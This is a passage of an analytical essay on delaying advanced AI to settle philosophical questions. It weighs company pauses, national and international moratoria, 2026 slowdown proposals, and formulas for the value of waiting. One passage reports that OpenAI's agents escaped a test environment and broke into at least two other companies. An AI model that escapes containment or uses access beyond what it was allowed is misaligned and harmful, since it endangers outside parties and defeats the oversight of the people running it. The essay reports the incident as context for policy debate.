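Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive. It needs no regulator, and it is unlikely to become a permanent ban because it ends when a competitor catches up. If the danger were obvious, the competitor might agree to stop too, and the pause could then last until a third developer caught up. But he thinks it is unclear who is ahead now, and that any lead is a few months.

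Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, supports his view. In its data from spring 2026, OpenAI's best model scored about 159, Google's 157 and Anthropic's 156. Eight points then corresponded to about four months of progress, so OpenAI was perhaps six weeks ahead, though the margins of error overlapped. In November, Hong's article for Epoch AI reported that the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly tied on the same index. The scores cover only released models, so the true gaps could be larger.

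A three-month pause can also erase a six-month lead if AI helps a rival work twice as fast in the meantime. But followers learn a lot from the leader, and they would have less to copy if the leader stopped.

A company that pauses training won't necessarily spend the time on philosophy. Companies use a pause to work on whatever made them pause, and so far that has been safety. Anthropic recently delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), this let the company move staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that over 100 people moved to safety work.

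### One country stopping

The United States could halt all its developers at once, which would preserve their positions relative to one another but let foreign companies gain on them. The AI Futures Project, the group behind Lifland's forecasts, thinks the government could already make American companies slow down, even with little time to prepare.

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The race looks closer in Stanford's AI Index, which put the performance gap between the two countries' best models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026). The two findings are compatible, since a gain of a few per cent on a test can take months.

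The American lead in computing capacity is larger. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This compares two sites rather than two countries, but it suggests that Chinese developers might reach the American level fairly soon and then advance more slowly. An American halt could therefore last somewhat longer than seven months before China was far ahead. A halt would also give China a strong reason to build more data centres.

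Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would also stay in circulation after an American halt. In early 2026, they trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an estimate, published in October, of a six-to-seven-month gap in cybersecurity skills. *How far behind are open models?* compared the two kinds of model on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, so the private tests probably give a better estimate of the gap.

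The table shows how much each lead would reduce the chance of serious philosophical error if the leader spent the whole lead on philosophy. It uses the rates given earlier for a well-funded effort without AI and for AI that does a thousand years of philosophy in five years.

| Lead | Length | Reduction with people alone | Reduction with the fastest AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI over its nearest rival, spring 2026 | 1.5 months | 0.02–0.03 points | 0.6–1.3 points |
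| Closed over open-weight models, early 2026 | 4 months | 0.04–0.08 points | 1.7–3.3 points |
| US over Chinese models, average | 7 months | 0.08–0.15 points | 2.9–5.8 points |
| US over Chinese models, largest | 14 months | 0.15–0.29 points | 5.8–11.7 points |

People working without AI help would need at least forty years for a ten-point improvement, nearly seventy times the average American lead. The century Dai thought likely is about 170 times that lead. Nobody can do philosophy at that pace and stay ahead of a competitor only months behind. The last column is much more favorable, but it assumes the leader already has an AI that is superb at philosophy.

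A government can extend a halt beyond its country's lead in AI if it accepts that other countries will overtake it. Bostrom thinks government moratoria carry more risks than a single company's pause. If the military is exempt, AI work may move into secret programmes with less democratic oversight, and whoever controls them could find it easier to seize power. He also thinks a moratorium that officials adopt for practical reasons is less likely to become permanent than one that a mass movement wins by making the idea of superintelligence shameful.

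Instead of a ban, a government could allow deployment once a system meets certain standards. Bostrom warns that sensible safety criteria might be hard to write precisely enough. A standard for having understood population ethics would be even harder to write.

### A verified international halt

If every country stopped building AI systems beyond the present frontier, and inspectors could confirm it, no country would pull ahead. The countries behind would probably gain ground, however, because they could still catch up to the frontier. When the ban ended, several developers might be level, with none far enough ahead to pause before deployment. Negotiators could avoid this by freezing every country at its current level, but the countries behind would have little reason to sign.

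The treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares propose would ban research into better algorithms as well as advanced AI and its hardware. It has no end date, although Bostrom notes that they seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. They suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to guide humanity through the transition. This resembles Dai's hope for enhanced philosophers, but the geniuses' job would be to keep everyone alive.

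The treaty is broad because a narrower one would weaken with time. Suppose it costs $10 billion to train a dangerous system today, and better chips and algorithms halve the cost every year. After ten years it would cost about $10 million, and after twenty about $10,000. Inspectors would at first have to watch a few enormous data centres, but later ordinary businesses and perhaps homes. This is a realistic concern, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models able to run on consumer hardware matched the best existing models within a year or less. Banning research into algorithms would slow the fall in cost, but that research needs only people and modest computers, which are much easier to hide than a data centre.

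A secret project also becomes more likely the longer a ban lasts. If ten countries could each start one, and each has a 0.5% chance a year of doing so without being caught, the chance of at least one secret project is 22% over five years and 87% over forty. Inspectors could lower these odds, and most secret projects would probably fail. But the governments most willing to break a treaty may be the least interested in whether their values are correct.

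Bostrom describes a smaller agreement that might be practical if American and Chinese developers were about equally advanced. Both countries would suspend large training runs for a fixed time, and inspectors would check that their biggest AI centres were idle. That could give safety researchers some extra months. Only the full treaty would last long enough for philosophers to resolve the philosophical questions without AI. But governments that had signed it out of fear of extinction might leave once engineers told them the systems were safe.

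### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are. Several are especially serious when the pause is meant to resolve philosophical questions.

A delay could let a less careful developer take the lead. Suppose the leader has a 60% chance of locking in a serious error if it launches now, and a careless rival would have a 75% chance. Seven months of unaided philosophy would lower the leader's chance of error by at most 0.15 percentage points. If the delay also raised the rival's chance of launching first from zero to more than about 1%, it would do more harm than good. With the fastest AI philosophers, the leader's chance of error would fall by roughly three to six points, so it could accept a 17–29% chance of losing the race. A leader should therefore risk its position only for a very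 productive delay, unless the rival is just as likely to get the philosophy right.

Another danger comes from stockpiled computing power. If governments banned large training runs for five years while the supply of AI chips doubled annually, developers would have 32 times as much computing power when the ban ended as when it began. If researchers also doubled the efficiency of their algorithms each year, the effect would be like having about 1,000 times as much. AI might then advance in one leap through stages that would otherwise have taken years, and people would have no chance to get used to weaker systems first. They would also lose the period in which fairly capable AI could help them with philosophy before anyone had the power to make a mistake permanent.

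A pause can also come too early. If it seems to achieve nothing, people may refuse to pause again when it would be more useful. Anyone who expects AI to be good at philosophy should therefore hesitate to support a pause before capable AI exists.

Finally, people might never end the pause. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who intends to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait another minute. The pause could also continue indefinitely without any weakness of will, if the people in charge are healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades and their successors always feel the same way. He expects competition to usually prevent this, but not if one dominant developer or an international body controls the timing. Philosophers would make the problem worse, because they could always truthfully say that the questions were still open.

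### Whether developers have to race

Much of this assumes that anyone who can build powerful AI will want to build it first. Katja Grace disputes that assumption in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), pointing out that people often decline to develop valuable technologies. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection that killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Without an explicit agreement, countries with very different cultures have avoided cloning humans and editing their genes, and Chinese authorities imprisoned someone who edited the genes of babies there.

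These examples are good evidence that restraint can last for decades without a world government. Gene editing is particularly relevant, because some of the objections to it are ethical. But the strep A deaths show that restraint can also do harm. And restraint is easier with cloning, because a country that refuses to clone people doesn't have to fear that a neighbour that does will soon conquer it.

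Grace also argues that an arms race is the wrong model if AI might kill everyone. In her simplest game, two players each own ten units, and building costs one. A player who builds alone takes everything the other has. Her later versions add a chance, p, that building destroys everything both players own. The average payoffs to one player are then as follows.

| | The other player holds back | The other player builds |
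|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Build | 9 − 20p | −1 − 10p |

When p is below 45%, building is better whatever the other player does, which makes the game an ordinary arms race. When p is above 90%, holding back is always better. In between, each player should do what the other does. At 50%, for instance, a player who builds while the other holds back loses one unit on average, but a player who holds back while the other builds loses ten. Two players who trust each other can therefore both hold back, since neither has a reason to cheat.

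The thresholds depend on stakes that Grace acknowledges she made up. Losing all of humanity is far worse than losing ten times the cost of a research project, so real governments might want to hold back at a much lower p. The example still shows why talking to a rival can be more valuable than getting ahead of it.

This argument supports waiting for safety better than it supports waiting for philosophy. Once engineers had made the AI reasonably safe, p would be low, and the game would be much closer to an arms race. Both sides could still hold back if they thought that launching with the wrong values would be a disaster. But two governments that fear extinction may each be happy with their own values and think the real disaster would be for the other side's values to win.

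Grace offers a partial answer by asking whether foreign values are worse, since any humans with vast intelligence to help them might have a similar chance of creating something wonderful. If so, losing the race matters less, and there is less reason to run it. Her imaginary opponent replies that the other side may be more foolish, or may lock in a badly thought-out version of its values. Grace leaves the question open, saying she would need to work it out on paper.

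One of her more detailed models gave a surprising result. If a rival puts everything into speed, the developer should put everything into safety, even though it then has no chance of winning. Half of its safety work benefits the rival, and it is better for a rival to win with decent safety than for the developer to win with little. Philosophers could help a rival in the same way, since anyone can read a published argument, but the rival has to be persuaded by it, which is harder than copying a safety technique that visibly works.

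### Who could forbid innovation for so long

Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, thinks that a delay of centuries would require a world government. He argues that most irreversible change comes from many people making small choices that push in the same direction. Within a few decades, the combined result is so widespread that it is extremely hard to reverse. Guards can watch for a few specific disasters, such as a nuclear launch, but to prevent all of these gradual changes for centuries, an authority would have to supervise almost everything people do.

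Hanson also expects this authority to change what people want. Those who grew up in a static society devoted to debating values might come to regard it as ideal. If ending the debate required a strong consensus, a small group could block it, perhaps forever, causing the lock-in that the debate was meant to avoid. Felix Stocker objects that making the world safe would require irreversible decisions even before the reflection begins.

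This objection is powerful against freezing society but much weaker against a moratorium on one technology. Hanson allows that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time to think about especially important actions. A five-year ban on training more powerful AI might need little more than inspectors at large data centres. But if philosophers need forty years and the cost of training keeps falling, the ban could require control over ordinary computers and scientific research, which would bring it closer to the government Hanson fears.

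A moratorium could also expire unless countries renewed it. Suppose it came up for renewal every five years and each renewal had a 90% chance of passing. The ban would have less than a 2% chance of still being in force just before year 200, so it probably wouldn't last forever. But it would have only a 48% chance of lasting until just before year 40. An expiry date therefore reduces the risk of a permanent ban but makes it harder for philosophers to get the time they need. Renewals may also get easier to pass as people become used to the ban, which is Hanson's point.

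A reader suggested that a long reflection could allow changes that are hard to reverse and forbid only those that could not be reversed even in principle. Hanson answered that reversibility depends on effort, and that with enough of it people might be able to undo almost anything except extinction. This seems wrong about space settlement. Nobody could recall a probe that had left the Solar System at close to the speed of light, or catch it with another one. An authority that only had to stop such launches would need far less power than one that had to stop every lasting change on Earth. Postponing irreversible uses is therefore the easiest kind of delay to enforce, at least until launches become cheap and easy to hide.

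### What people are proposing now

Support for slowing AI grew quickly in 2026. On July 28, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives had signed it. By August 2 it had 1,324 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (Willison, 2026).

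The signatories of the letter that Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. They wanted these tools because, they said, society may need time to deal with emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. They also said that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

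The statement came a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. He later said developers might have to slow down so society could prepare for new capabilities.

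In September, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, citing this incident and AI's growing ability to improve itself. He argued that calls to slow down in 2023 had made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that an extra year or two of alignment work could now greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they could check whether it kept its promises. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from the same month, advocated similar steps for the whole industry.

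*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legislation that would include a limit on the speed of self-improvement. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He recommends that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build better ones. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days and may extend that period.

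Even a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by much less than the year or two Amodei hoped for. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays were this short because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The result depends on a single model of AI progress, but this explanation is convincing.

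Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks that developers should stop altogether and that a 14-day wait for each generation of models is hopelessly inadequate. With six more generations, as he supposes, the waits would delay progress by only 84 days even if all research stopped during them.

The table compares the main proposals, including a September joint letter from the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws (New York State Assembly, 2026).

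| Proposal | What would slow or stop | How long | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nothing yet | Not specified | Emerging risks, security and oversight |
| State lawmakers' letter | The race between leading laboratories | Until safety work has overtaken it | Alignment and safety |
| Amodei's waiting period | Use of each new model to improve later ones | 60–90 days per model | Control of self-improvement |
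| Anthropic's waiting period | The same, at Anthropic only | 14 days per model | Control of self-improvement |
| Anthropic's training delay | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks | Safety and security |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty | Advanced AI everywhere | No end date | Human extinction |

None of these proposals gives unresolved philosophical questions as a reason for delay. Amodei comes closest when he writes that society must have a say in how people use AI and that more time for public deliberation would be good. Voters could use that time to discuss digital minds or space settlement, but he doesn't mention either. He would let AI go ahead once it was safe enough, even if voters had reached no conclusions.

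If a 60-day waiting period delayed superintelligence by 126 days, philosophers could also use those 126 days. But a well-funded effort without AI might reduce the chance of serious error by at most 0.09 percentage points.

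## Calculating how long a delay is worth

Whether a gain of 0.09 percentage points justifies waiting 126 days depends on the other losses the wait would cause. A simple formula can combine the main gains and losses. Nobody has measured most of its inputs, so it is only an illustration, but it helps show which inputs matter.

### One formula for the gains and losses

Under Binder's rule, humanity should keep waiting as long as each year raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion than the background risk. To adapt the rule, suppose that the engineers have finished their work, and replace the chance of a successful launch with the share of the future's value that escapes philosophical error. If humanity starts after T years, the expected value is

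W(T) = e^(−(h+g)T) × (1 − ε × e^(−φT)).

A value of 1 stands for a future that starts today without any philosophical error. The formula has four inputs:

- **ε** is the expected loss from philosophical error if humanity starts today, which was 0.30 in the running example.
- **φ** is the rate at which waiting removes that loss each year.
- **h** is the yearly background risk, which a successful start would end.
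- **g** is the yearly loss of reachable galaxies, which Ord puts at one part in 5 billion, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Another year of waiting costs a proportion h + g of everything humanity could still have, and it recovers a proportion φ of the remaining error. At the start, the recovery is larger than the cost only if

φε / (1 − ε) > h + g.

If this condition fails, humanity should start at once. If it holds, setting the derivative of W to zero shows that humanity should wait until the remaining error has fallen to (h + g) / (φ + h + g). The best wait is therefore

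T* = (1/φ) × ln(ε(φ + h + g) / (h + g)).

The table works through three cases with ε = 0.30.

| Background risk each year (h) | Error removed each year (φ) | Best wait | Value if humanity starts now | Value after the best wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | None | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 119 years | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 0.1% | About 14,000 years | 0.70 | Almost 1 |

With an annual background risk of catastrophe of 0.1% and slow philosophical progress, a year of waiting would raise the value of the future by about 0.04%, but the added risk would reduce its expected value by 0.1%. If philosophers worked ten times as fast, waiting 119 years would cut the expected loss from 0.30 to 0.09, but with an 11% chance of catastrophe during the wait.

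If there is no background risk, even slow progress in philosophy justifies a wait of 14,000 years, because humanity loses only about three galaxies a year. Over the whole wait, it would lose about three millionths of the total. Most of the benefit comes early, since the first 3,000 years would remove 95% of the error. The 14,000-year result is close to the "perhaps tens of thousands of years" that the EA Forum's entry on the long reflection quotes from Hilary Greaves and colleagues.

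A long reflection makes sense only once the world is safe. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, the cumulative chance of catastrophe reaches 30% after 357 years. That equals the whole expected loss from philosophical error, so a longer wait would be worse than starting now even if it answered every question correctly. A wait of ten thousand years would be worthwhile only if the risk were below about one in 28,000 a year.

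### How much the inputs matter

The highest earlier estimate was that people working without AI could reduce a 75% chance of serious error by 0.25 percentage points a year, so φ would be about 0.33%. With a background risk of 0.1%, this is barely enough to justify a delay. The best delay is 79 years, which raises the expected value from 0.70 to 0.71. Three generations would be waiting for a gain of less than 2%, and if the background risk were 0.15%, no delay would be worthwhile.

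The expected loss from error matters just as much, and earlier estimates of it ranged from 0.01 to 0.30. The table shows the slowest progress that would justify any delay.

| Expected loss from error | 0.01% background risk | 0.1% background risk | 0.5% background risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.02% a year | 0.23% a year | 1.2% a year |
| 0.06 | 0.16% a year | 1.6% a year | 7.8% a year |
| 0.01 | 1% a year | 9.9% a year | 50% a year |

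People working alone would remove at most 0.33% of the error each year, which could justify a delay in three of the nine cases. AI at the fastest speed considered earlier would remove 7–13%, which is clearly enough in six cases and might be enough in two more. So the case for waiting is much stronger if AI does the philosophy, although that requires building the AI first.

Only the background risk that AI would remove counts toward h. If AI removed 80% of a 0.1% risk, h would be 0.08%. It would be negative if AI increased the risk overall.

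The formula also assumes that philosophers remove the same proportion of the error every year. The result would change if, as Dai argues, later years can be worth more than earlier ones. Suppose philosophers achieve nothing for fifty years and then make a breakthrough that cuts the loss from 0.30 to 0.10. A one-year delay would be a waste, but with a 0.1% annual background risk, waiting fifty years would raise the expected value from 0.70 to 0.86. The condition for starting at once can be misleading if progress comes in jumps.

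### What people alive today should want

People alive today may die while they wait. In Bostrom's timing model, someone's remaining life expectancy if the launch happens after T years is

E(T) = (1 − e^(−m₀T)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀T) × (1 − p(T)) / m₁.

The part before the plus sign is the time they can expect to live before the launch, and the part after it is the time they can expect to live afterwards. The yearly death rates before and after are m₀ and m₁, and p(T) is the chance that the launch kills everyone. To study philosophical error instead, replace p(T) with ε × e^(−φT), as if an error destroyed that share of everyone's remaining life. Delay then helps only if

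φε > m₀(1 − ε) − m₁.

With Bostrom's death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, philosophers would have to remove at least 5.6% of the error each year. That is 24 times the 0.23% needed on an impersonal view with a background risk of 0.1%. At the real death rate of about 0.75%, they would have to remove 1.5% a year, still several times what people could manage alone. AI that removed 10% a year would justify a wait of about four years at Bostrom's death rates.

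Even these figures overstate the case for delay. The 0.30 is a share of the value of the whole future, and most of that value lies in the lives of people who don't exist yet. If a tenth of the loss fell on people now alive, philosophers would have to remove 78% of the error a year, or 22% at the real death rate, which is still much faster than any speed considered so far.

### Subtracting safety work and the race

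Philosophers can work during any delay that engineers need for safety. If the launch risk starts at 10% and falls by 10% a year, and the background risk is 0.1%, safety alone justifies waiting 22 years. If philosophers remove 1% of the error a year, the value of starting rises from 0.70 to 0.74 over those 22 years, and philosophical progress has to justify only the remaining 97 years of the 119. Those 97 years raise the value by about 9%, compared with 15% for the full wait. At the more realistic rate of 0.33% a year, waiting another 57 years after the engineers finish would add only 0.8%.

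A delay could also help a careless rival to win or turn into a permanent ban. The simplest way to include these dangers is as a one-off loss, c, the share of the future's value that humanity can expect to lose because it delayed at all. The delay is then worthwhile only if

(1 − c) × W(T) > W(0).

In the 119-year case, c must be below 13%, or below 8% if humanity would have waited 22 years for safety anyway. For people working at 0.33%, the limits are 1.5% and 0.8%. It is hard to believe that anyone could enforce a ban for 79 years with so little chance of a disastrous side effect.

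A one-off loss can also make a short delay worse than none. If c were 2% in the 119-year case, philosophers would need about six and a half years to make enough progress to offset the loss.

In a real race, the risk from delay is less regular. It is small while a developer or country is still ahead, and much larger once rivals catch up. If the United States spent its average seven-month lead over China on philosophy, AI that removed 10% of the error each year would raise the expected value by about 2.4%, while people working without AI would raise it by about 0.03%.

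### Comparing the three kinds of delay

The table assumes a background risk of 0.1%, an expected loss of 0.30 and an impersonal view. Race effects are not included.

| Kind of delay | Who does the philosophy | Error removed each year | Best wait | Value after the wait | What people alive now give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping early | People alone, at their fastest | 0.33% | 79 years | 0.71 | All of AI's benefits until it ends |
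| Pausing before deployment | Very fast AI | 10% | 34 years | 0.96 | Nearly all of AI's benefits until it ends |
| Postponing irreversible uses | Very fast AI | 10% | 34 years | 0.96 | Very little |

Someone who expects a good AI-assisted pause later has almost no philosophical reason to also stop early. People working without AI would take ten years to remove as much error as the fast AI would remove in four months. Stopping early for ten years would therefore add a 1% chance of catastrophe and shorten the later pause by only four months.

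Postponing only the irreversible uses of AI gives the same philosophical benefit as a pause without delaying medicine for patients. It may do better than the table indicates, since people could use the AI to reduce background risk during the wait. It is also the best option if AI turns out to be less help with philosophy than hoped. If AI only did a century's philosophy in a decade, it would remove 0.3–0.7% of the error a year, hardly more than people could manage alone. A pause would then take decades and lead to millions of deaths, but leaving other star systems alone for a few centuries would still sacrifice little.

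### Drawing the line and holding it

This depends on whether people can tell which uses are irreversible. Sending probes to other galaxies is an easy case, but waiting until someone is about to leave the Solar System may be too late. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) points out that the Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. A country that captured much of that energy could outgrow all the others without using force, and might then decide what happened everywhere else.

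The essay suggests that restrictions could start automatically, for example once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. Negotiators of any new space treaty could also add a clause requiring international agreement for travel beyond the Solar System. The clause might meet little resistance now, because hardly anyone involved expects such travel soon.

Decisions about digital minds are harder to reverse or postpone. A company that creates a billion of them can switch them off, but that might be mass killing if they are conscious. If a government gave digital minds the vote for a twenty-year trial, they might vote to extend it. Waiting to create digital minds would be safer, but it could rule out many useful AI systems, because nobody knows which systems are conscious.

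The line doesn't have to hold forever to be useful. Suppose there is a constant yearly chance, b, that someone crosses it and makes the remaining error permanent. Ignoring background risk, the expected loss is

ε × b / (b + φ).

If the yearly chance b that someone crosses the line is 10%, and AI removes 10% of the error a year, the loss falls from 0.30 to 0.15, even though the line holds for only ten years on average. If people working without AI remove 0.33% a year, the loss falls only to 0.29. This assumes that whoever crosses the line is as wise as everyone else. The people most likely to cross it may be those who care least about getting the philosophy right, in which case the benefit would be smaller.

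### Learning by waiting and learning by using

Postponing only some uses would also let people learn from the others. Economists disagree about how valuable this is, largely because they assume different things about how people discover harm.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) assume that people learn about a new technology's dangers as time passes, whether or not they use it, and that some industries can't give it up once it proves harmful. They conclude that people should adopt the technology slowly and speed up only when they are fairly sure it won't cause a disaster. They also find that a technology that makes the economy grow faster should often spread more slowly, because it does more damage when it goes wrong and a short delay takes little away from its very large long-run benefit.

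Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover the harm only by using the technology. Suppose that using AI for one period brings a benefit of 1, but there is a 40% chance that it does 3 units of damage in every period of use. The expected loss in the first period is 0.2, so a cautious government might refuse. But if full use reveals the truth and people can stop, they will continue only in the 60% of cases where AI is harmless. If they value the second period 10% less than the first, the chance to continue is worth 0.54, for a total expected gain of 0.34. If they can't stop, they should expect a loss of 0.38 over the two periods.

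Starting early can therefore be the cautious choice when a use of AI is reversible. Doctors and teachers could learn a lot about living with advanced AI that nobody would discover during a ban. But Gans, like Acemoglu and Lensman, assumes that harm eventually becomes visible, so a long period without bad news is reassuring. Philosophical errors may never become visible. A society that exploits conscious software might see only rising profits and grow more confident every year that it is doing nothing wrong.

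### Expiry dates and reviews

Nobody knows how fast philosophers would make progress during a delay, which is a reason to review the delay partway through. Suppose they are equally likely to remove 1% of the error a year or none. If people have to fix the length of the delay in advance, they should choose 66 years, which raises the expected value from 0.70 to 0.72. If they could learn from a review after 20 years which case they were in, they could end the delay then if philosophers had made no progress, and otherwise wait the full 119 years. This would raise the expected value to 0.75, roughly doubling the gain.

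Such a review would be difficult, since philosophers disagree about whether their field has made progress. But even a crude review would be better than a promise to wait a century.

Forethought recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution and law to lapse after 19 years, because "the earth belongs always to the living generation". Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began with interim agreements. Its members started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought them into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

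A law could also expire after a set amount of computation instead of a set number of years. If AI packed a century of change into a decade, Jefferson's 19 years could contain as much change as the period since the Napoleonic Wars. Forethought thinks temporary rules are especially suitable for the rights of AI systems and the use of space, where people don't yet know what the right decision is.

### Aiming for a good stopping place

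MacAskill now puts less weight on the long reflection and more on what he calls viatopia. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines it as a halfway stage from which a society is likely to reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future is. Similarly, people lost in the wilderness can see that climbing to higher ground would help, even if they don't know where they should end up. The long reflection is one form viatopia might take.

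MacAskill's provisional list of what such a society needs includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, very little catastrophic risk, debates in which better arguments tend to win, and the ability to avoid wars. Advanced AI could help with nearly all of these. The idea is therefore a good reason to use AI widely while leaving the final decisions open, but only a weak reason to stop AI early.

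The list also contains a conflict between MacAskill's wish to keep a wide range of futures possible and his wish for the society to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn its institutions, which is a mild form of lock-in. The critics in the EA Forum's entry go further, arguing that safety and open options conflict so often that treating achieving safety and reflecting as separate stages may make no sense.

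The formula gives a rough idea of how much conflict people could tolerate. In the 14,000-year case, waiting raises the expected value from 0.70 to almost 1, so humanity could accept lasting damage of up to 30% from making the world safe. An imperfect peace treaty would fall well within that limit, but a world government with a one-in-three chance of becoming a permanent tyranny would exceed it.

### The calculation assumes answers to the questions it is about

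The choice between these formulas depends on population ethics, so people need to settle population ethics before they can decide how long to study it. If the background risk is 0.1% and philosophers remove 1% of the error a year, someone with an impersonal view should wait 119 years, while someone who counts only people alive today should start immediately.

The effect of discounting also depends on the model. On an impersonal view, discounting future welfare by 3% a year raises the progress needed to justify a delay from 0.23% a year to 7.2%. In Bostrom's model, the same discount rate lowers it from 5.6% to 2.6%. The effects are opposite because Bostrom counts the years people live before the launch, and discounting gives those years more weight relative to later ones, whereas the impersonal measure, W(T), counts nothing that happens during the wait.

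The size of ε also depends on ethics, since empty galaxies are a loss only if filling them is good. Bostrom avoids several of these difficulties by leaving out what he calls "arcane" matters, including infinite ethics and digital minds with moral status. This makes his models much easier to follow but excludes many of the questions that people would be waiting to answer.

The circularity doesn't make the problem hopeless, because people often have to decide how long to think about something before they know what they will conclude. A student can spend a year choosing a career without knowing exactly what a good choice would be worth. But the student is the one who gives up that year, whereas many of the people harmed by a long delay would die before anyone reached a conclusion.

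### Acting under moral uncertainty

A government could admit that it doesn't know which ethical view is right and look for a policy that takes several seriously. Philosophers disagree about how to do this. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes a diner, Kira, who can't decide whether animals matter morally. If she follows the theory she finds most likely, she orders the pork pie. If she chooses the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders clams. If she also considers how bad each mistake would be, she probably orders lentils.

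The same methods give different answers about AI. Suppose a government is 60% confident in an impersonal view and 40% confident in a person-affecting one. If it follows its favourite theory, it waits 119 years. But if its advisers point out that there are three impersonal views, each 20% likely, the person-affecting view becomes the favourite and the government launches at once, even though it has learned nothing new about ethics.

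Weighing the stakes avoids this problem but creates another, which Newberry and Ord call fanaticism. If each second of delay loses 10²⁹ potential lives, an impersonal view might determine the decision even if the government thought it only 1% likely. Newberry and Ord add that there is no accepted way to compare the stakes across moral theories.

They prefer a moral parliament. In their version, delegates for each theory bargain and then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. In the example, a 119-year ban would have a 60% chance of winning and an immediate launch 40%. Neither side would like those odds, so both would look for a deal.

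One obvious deal is to postpone only irreversible uses. The person-affecting delegates would get their cures. The impersonal delegates would expect 0.76 from the vote, which is 60% of 0.81 plus 40% of 0.70. With very fast AI doing the philosophy, the deal would give them 0.96 if the restriction held and 0.70 if it failed immediately, so they should accept if it had at least a 25% chance of holding. If a simple majority could impose the ban, they would require at least a 42% chance.

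A moral parliament is the best answer to the circularity, because its delegates can agree on a policy without agreeing about population ethics. But it doesn't remove the problem completely, since someone still has to choose the probabilities and the voting rule, and Newberry and Ord are only tentative about theirs. Real governments also have rivals who haven't agreed to follow the parliament's decision.

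### What keeping the option open is worth

Option value is the value of being able to put off a decision until one knows more. It seems to favour delay, since waiting too long is easier to correct than launching too early. But a delay is irreversible for those who die during it. Humanity as a whole keeps the option to launch later, but many of the people harmed by the delay will not live to use it.

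The option to decide later is also worth little if the wrong people hold it, which was the objection to leaving decisions about space settlement to later generations. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, an essay about preventing extinction, quotes Lukas Gloor's observation that if wise and modest altruists were in control, they would already have prevented most of the bad outcomes. One commenter gave the example of machines that reflect at length on whether paperclips should be green or blue before turning the universe into them.

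The same problem can ruin the case for a long delay. Suppose careful leaders are in charge in half of the possible futures, where the expected loss is 0.1, and careless leaders in the other half, where it is 0.5. The average expected loss is still 0.30, but if only the careful leaders would listen to philosophers, waiting can lower that average by at most 0.05. With a background risk of 0.1%, philosophers would then have to remove 1.4% of the error a year to justify waiting, six times as much as before, and the 119-year wait would no longer be worthwhile.

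Another commenter fairly complained that the essay's title sounded like an attack on keeping options open in general. Anthony DiGiovanni, whom the essay also quotes, warns that once people have settled distant stars, they may be too far apart to coordinate on any moral priority. Leaving those stars unsettled keeps the choice open for whoever is later wise enough to make it, and loses almost nothing in the meantime. The value of keeping it open still depends on who is in power when the time comes to choose, which is why Forethought's list of ways to keep options open begins with preventing autocracy.
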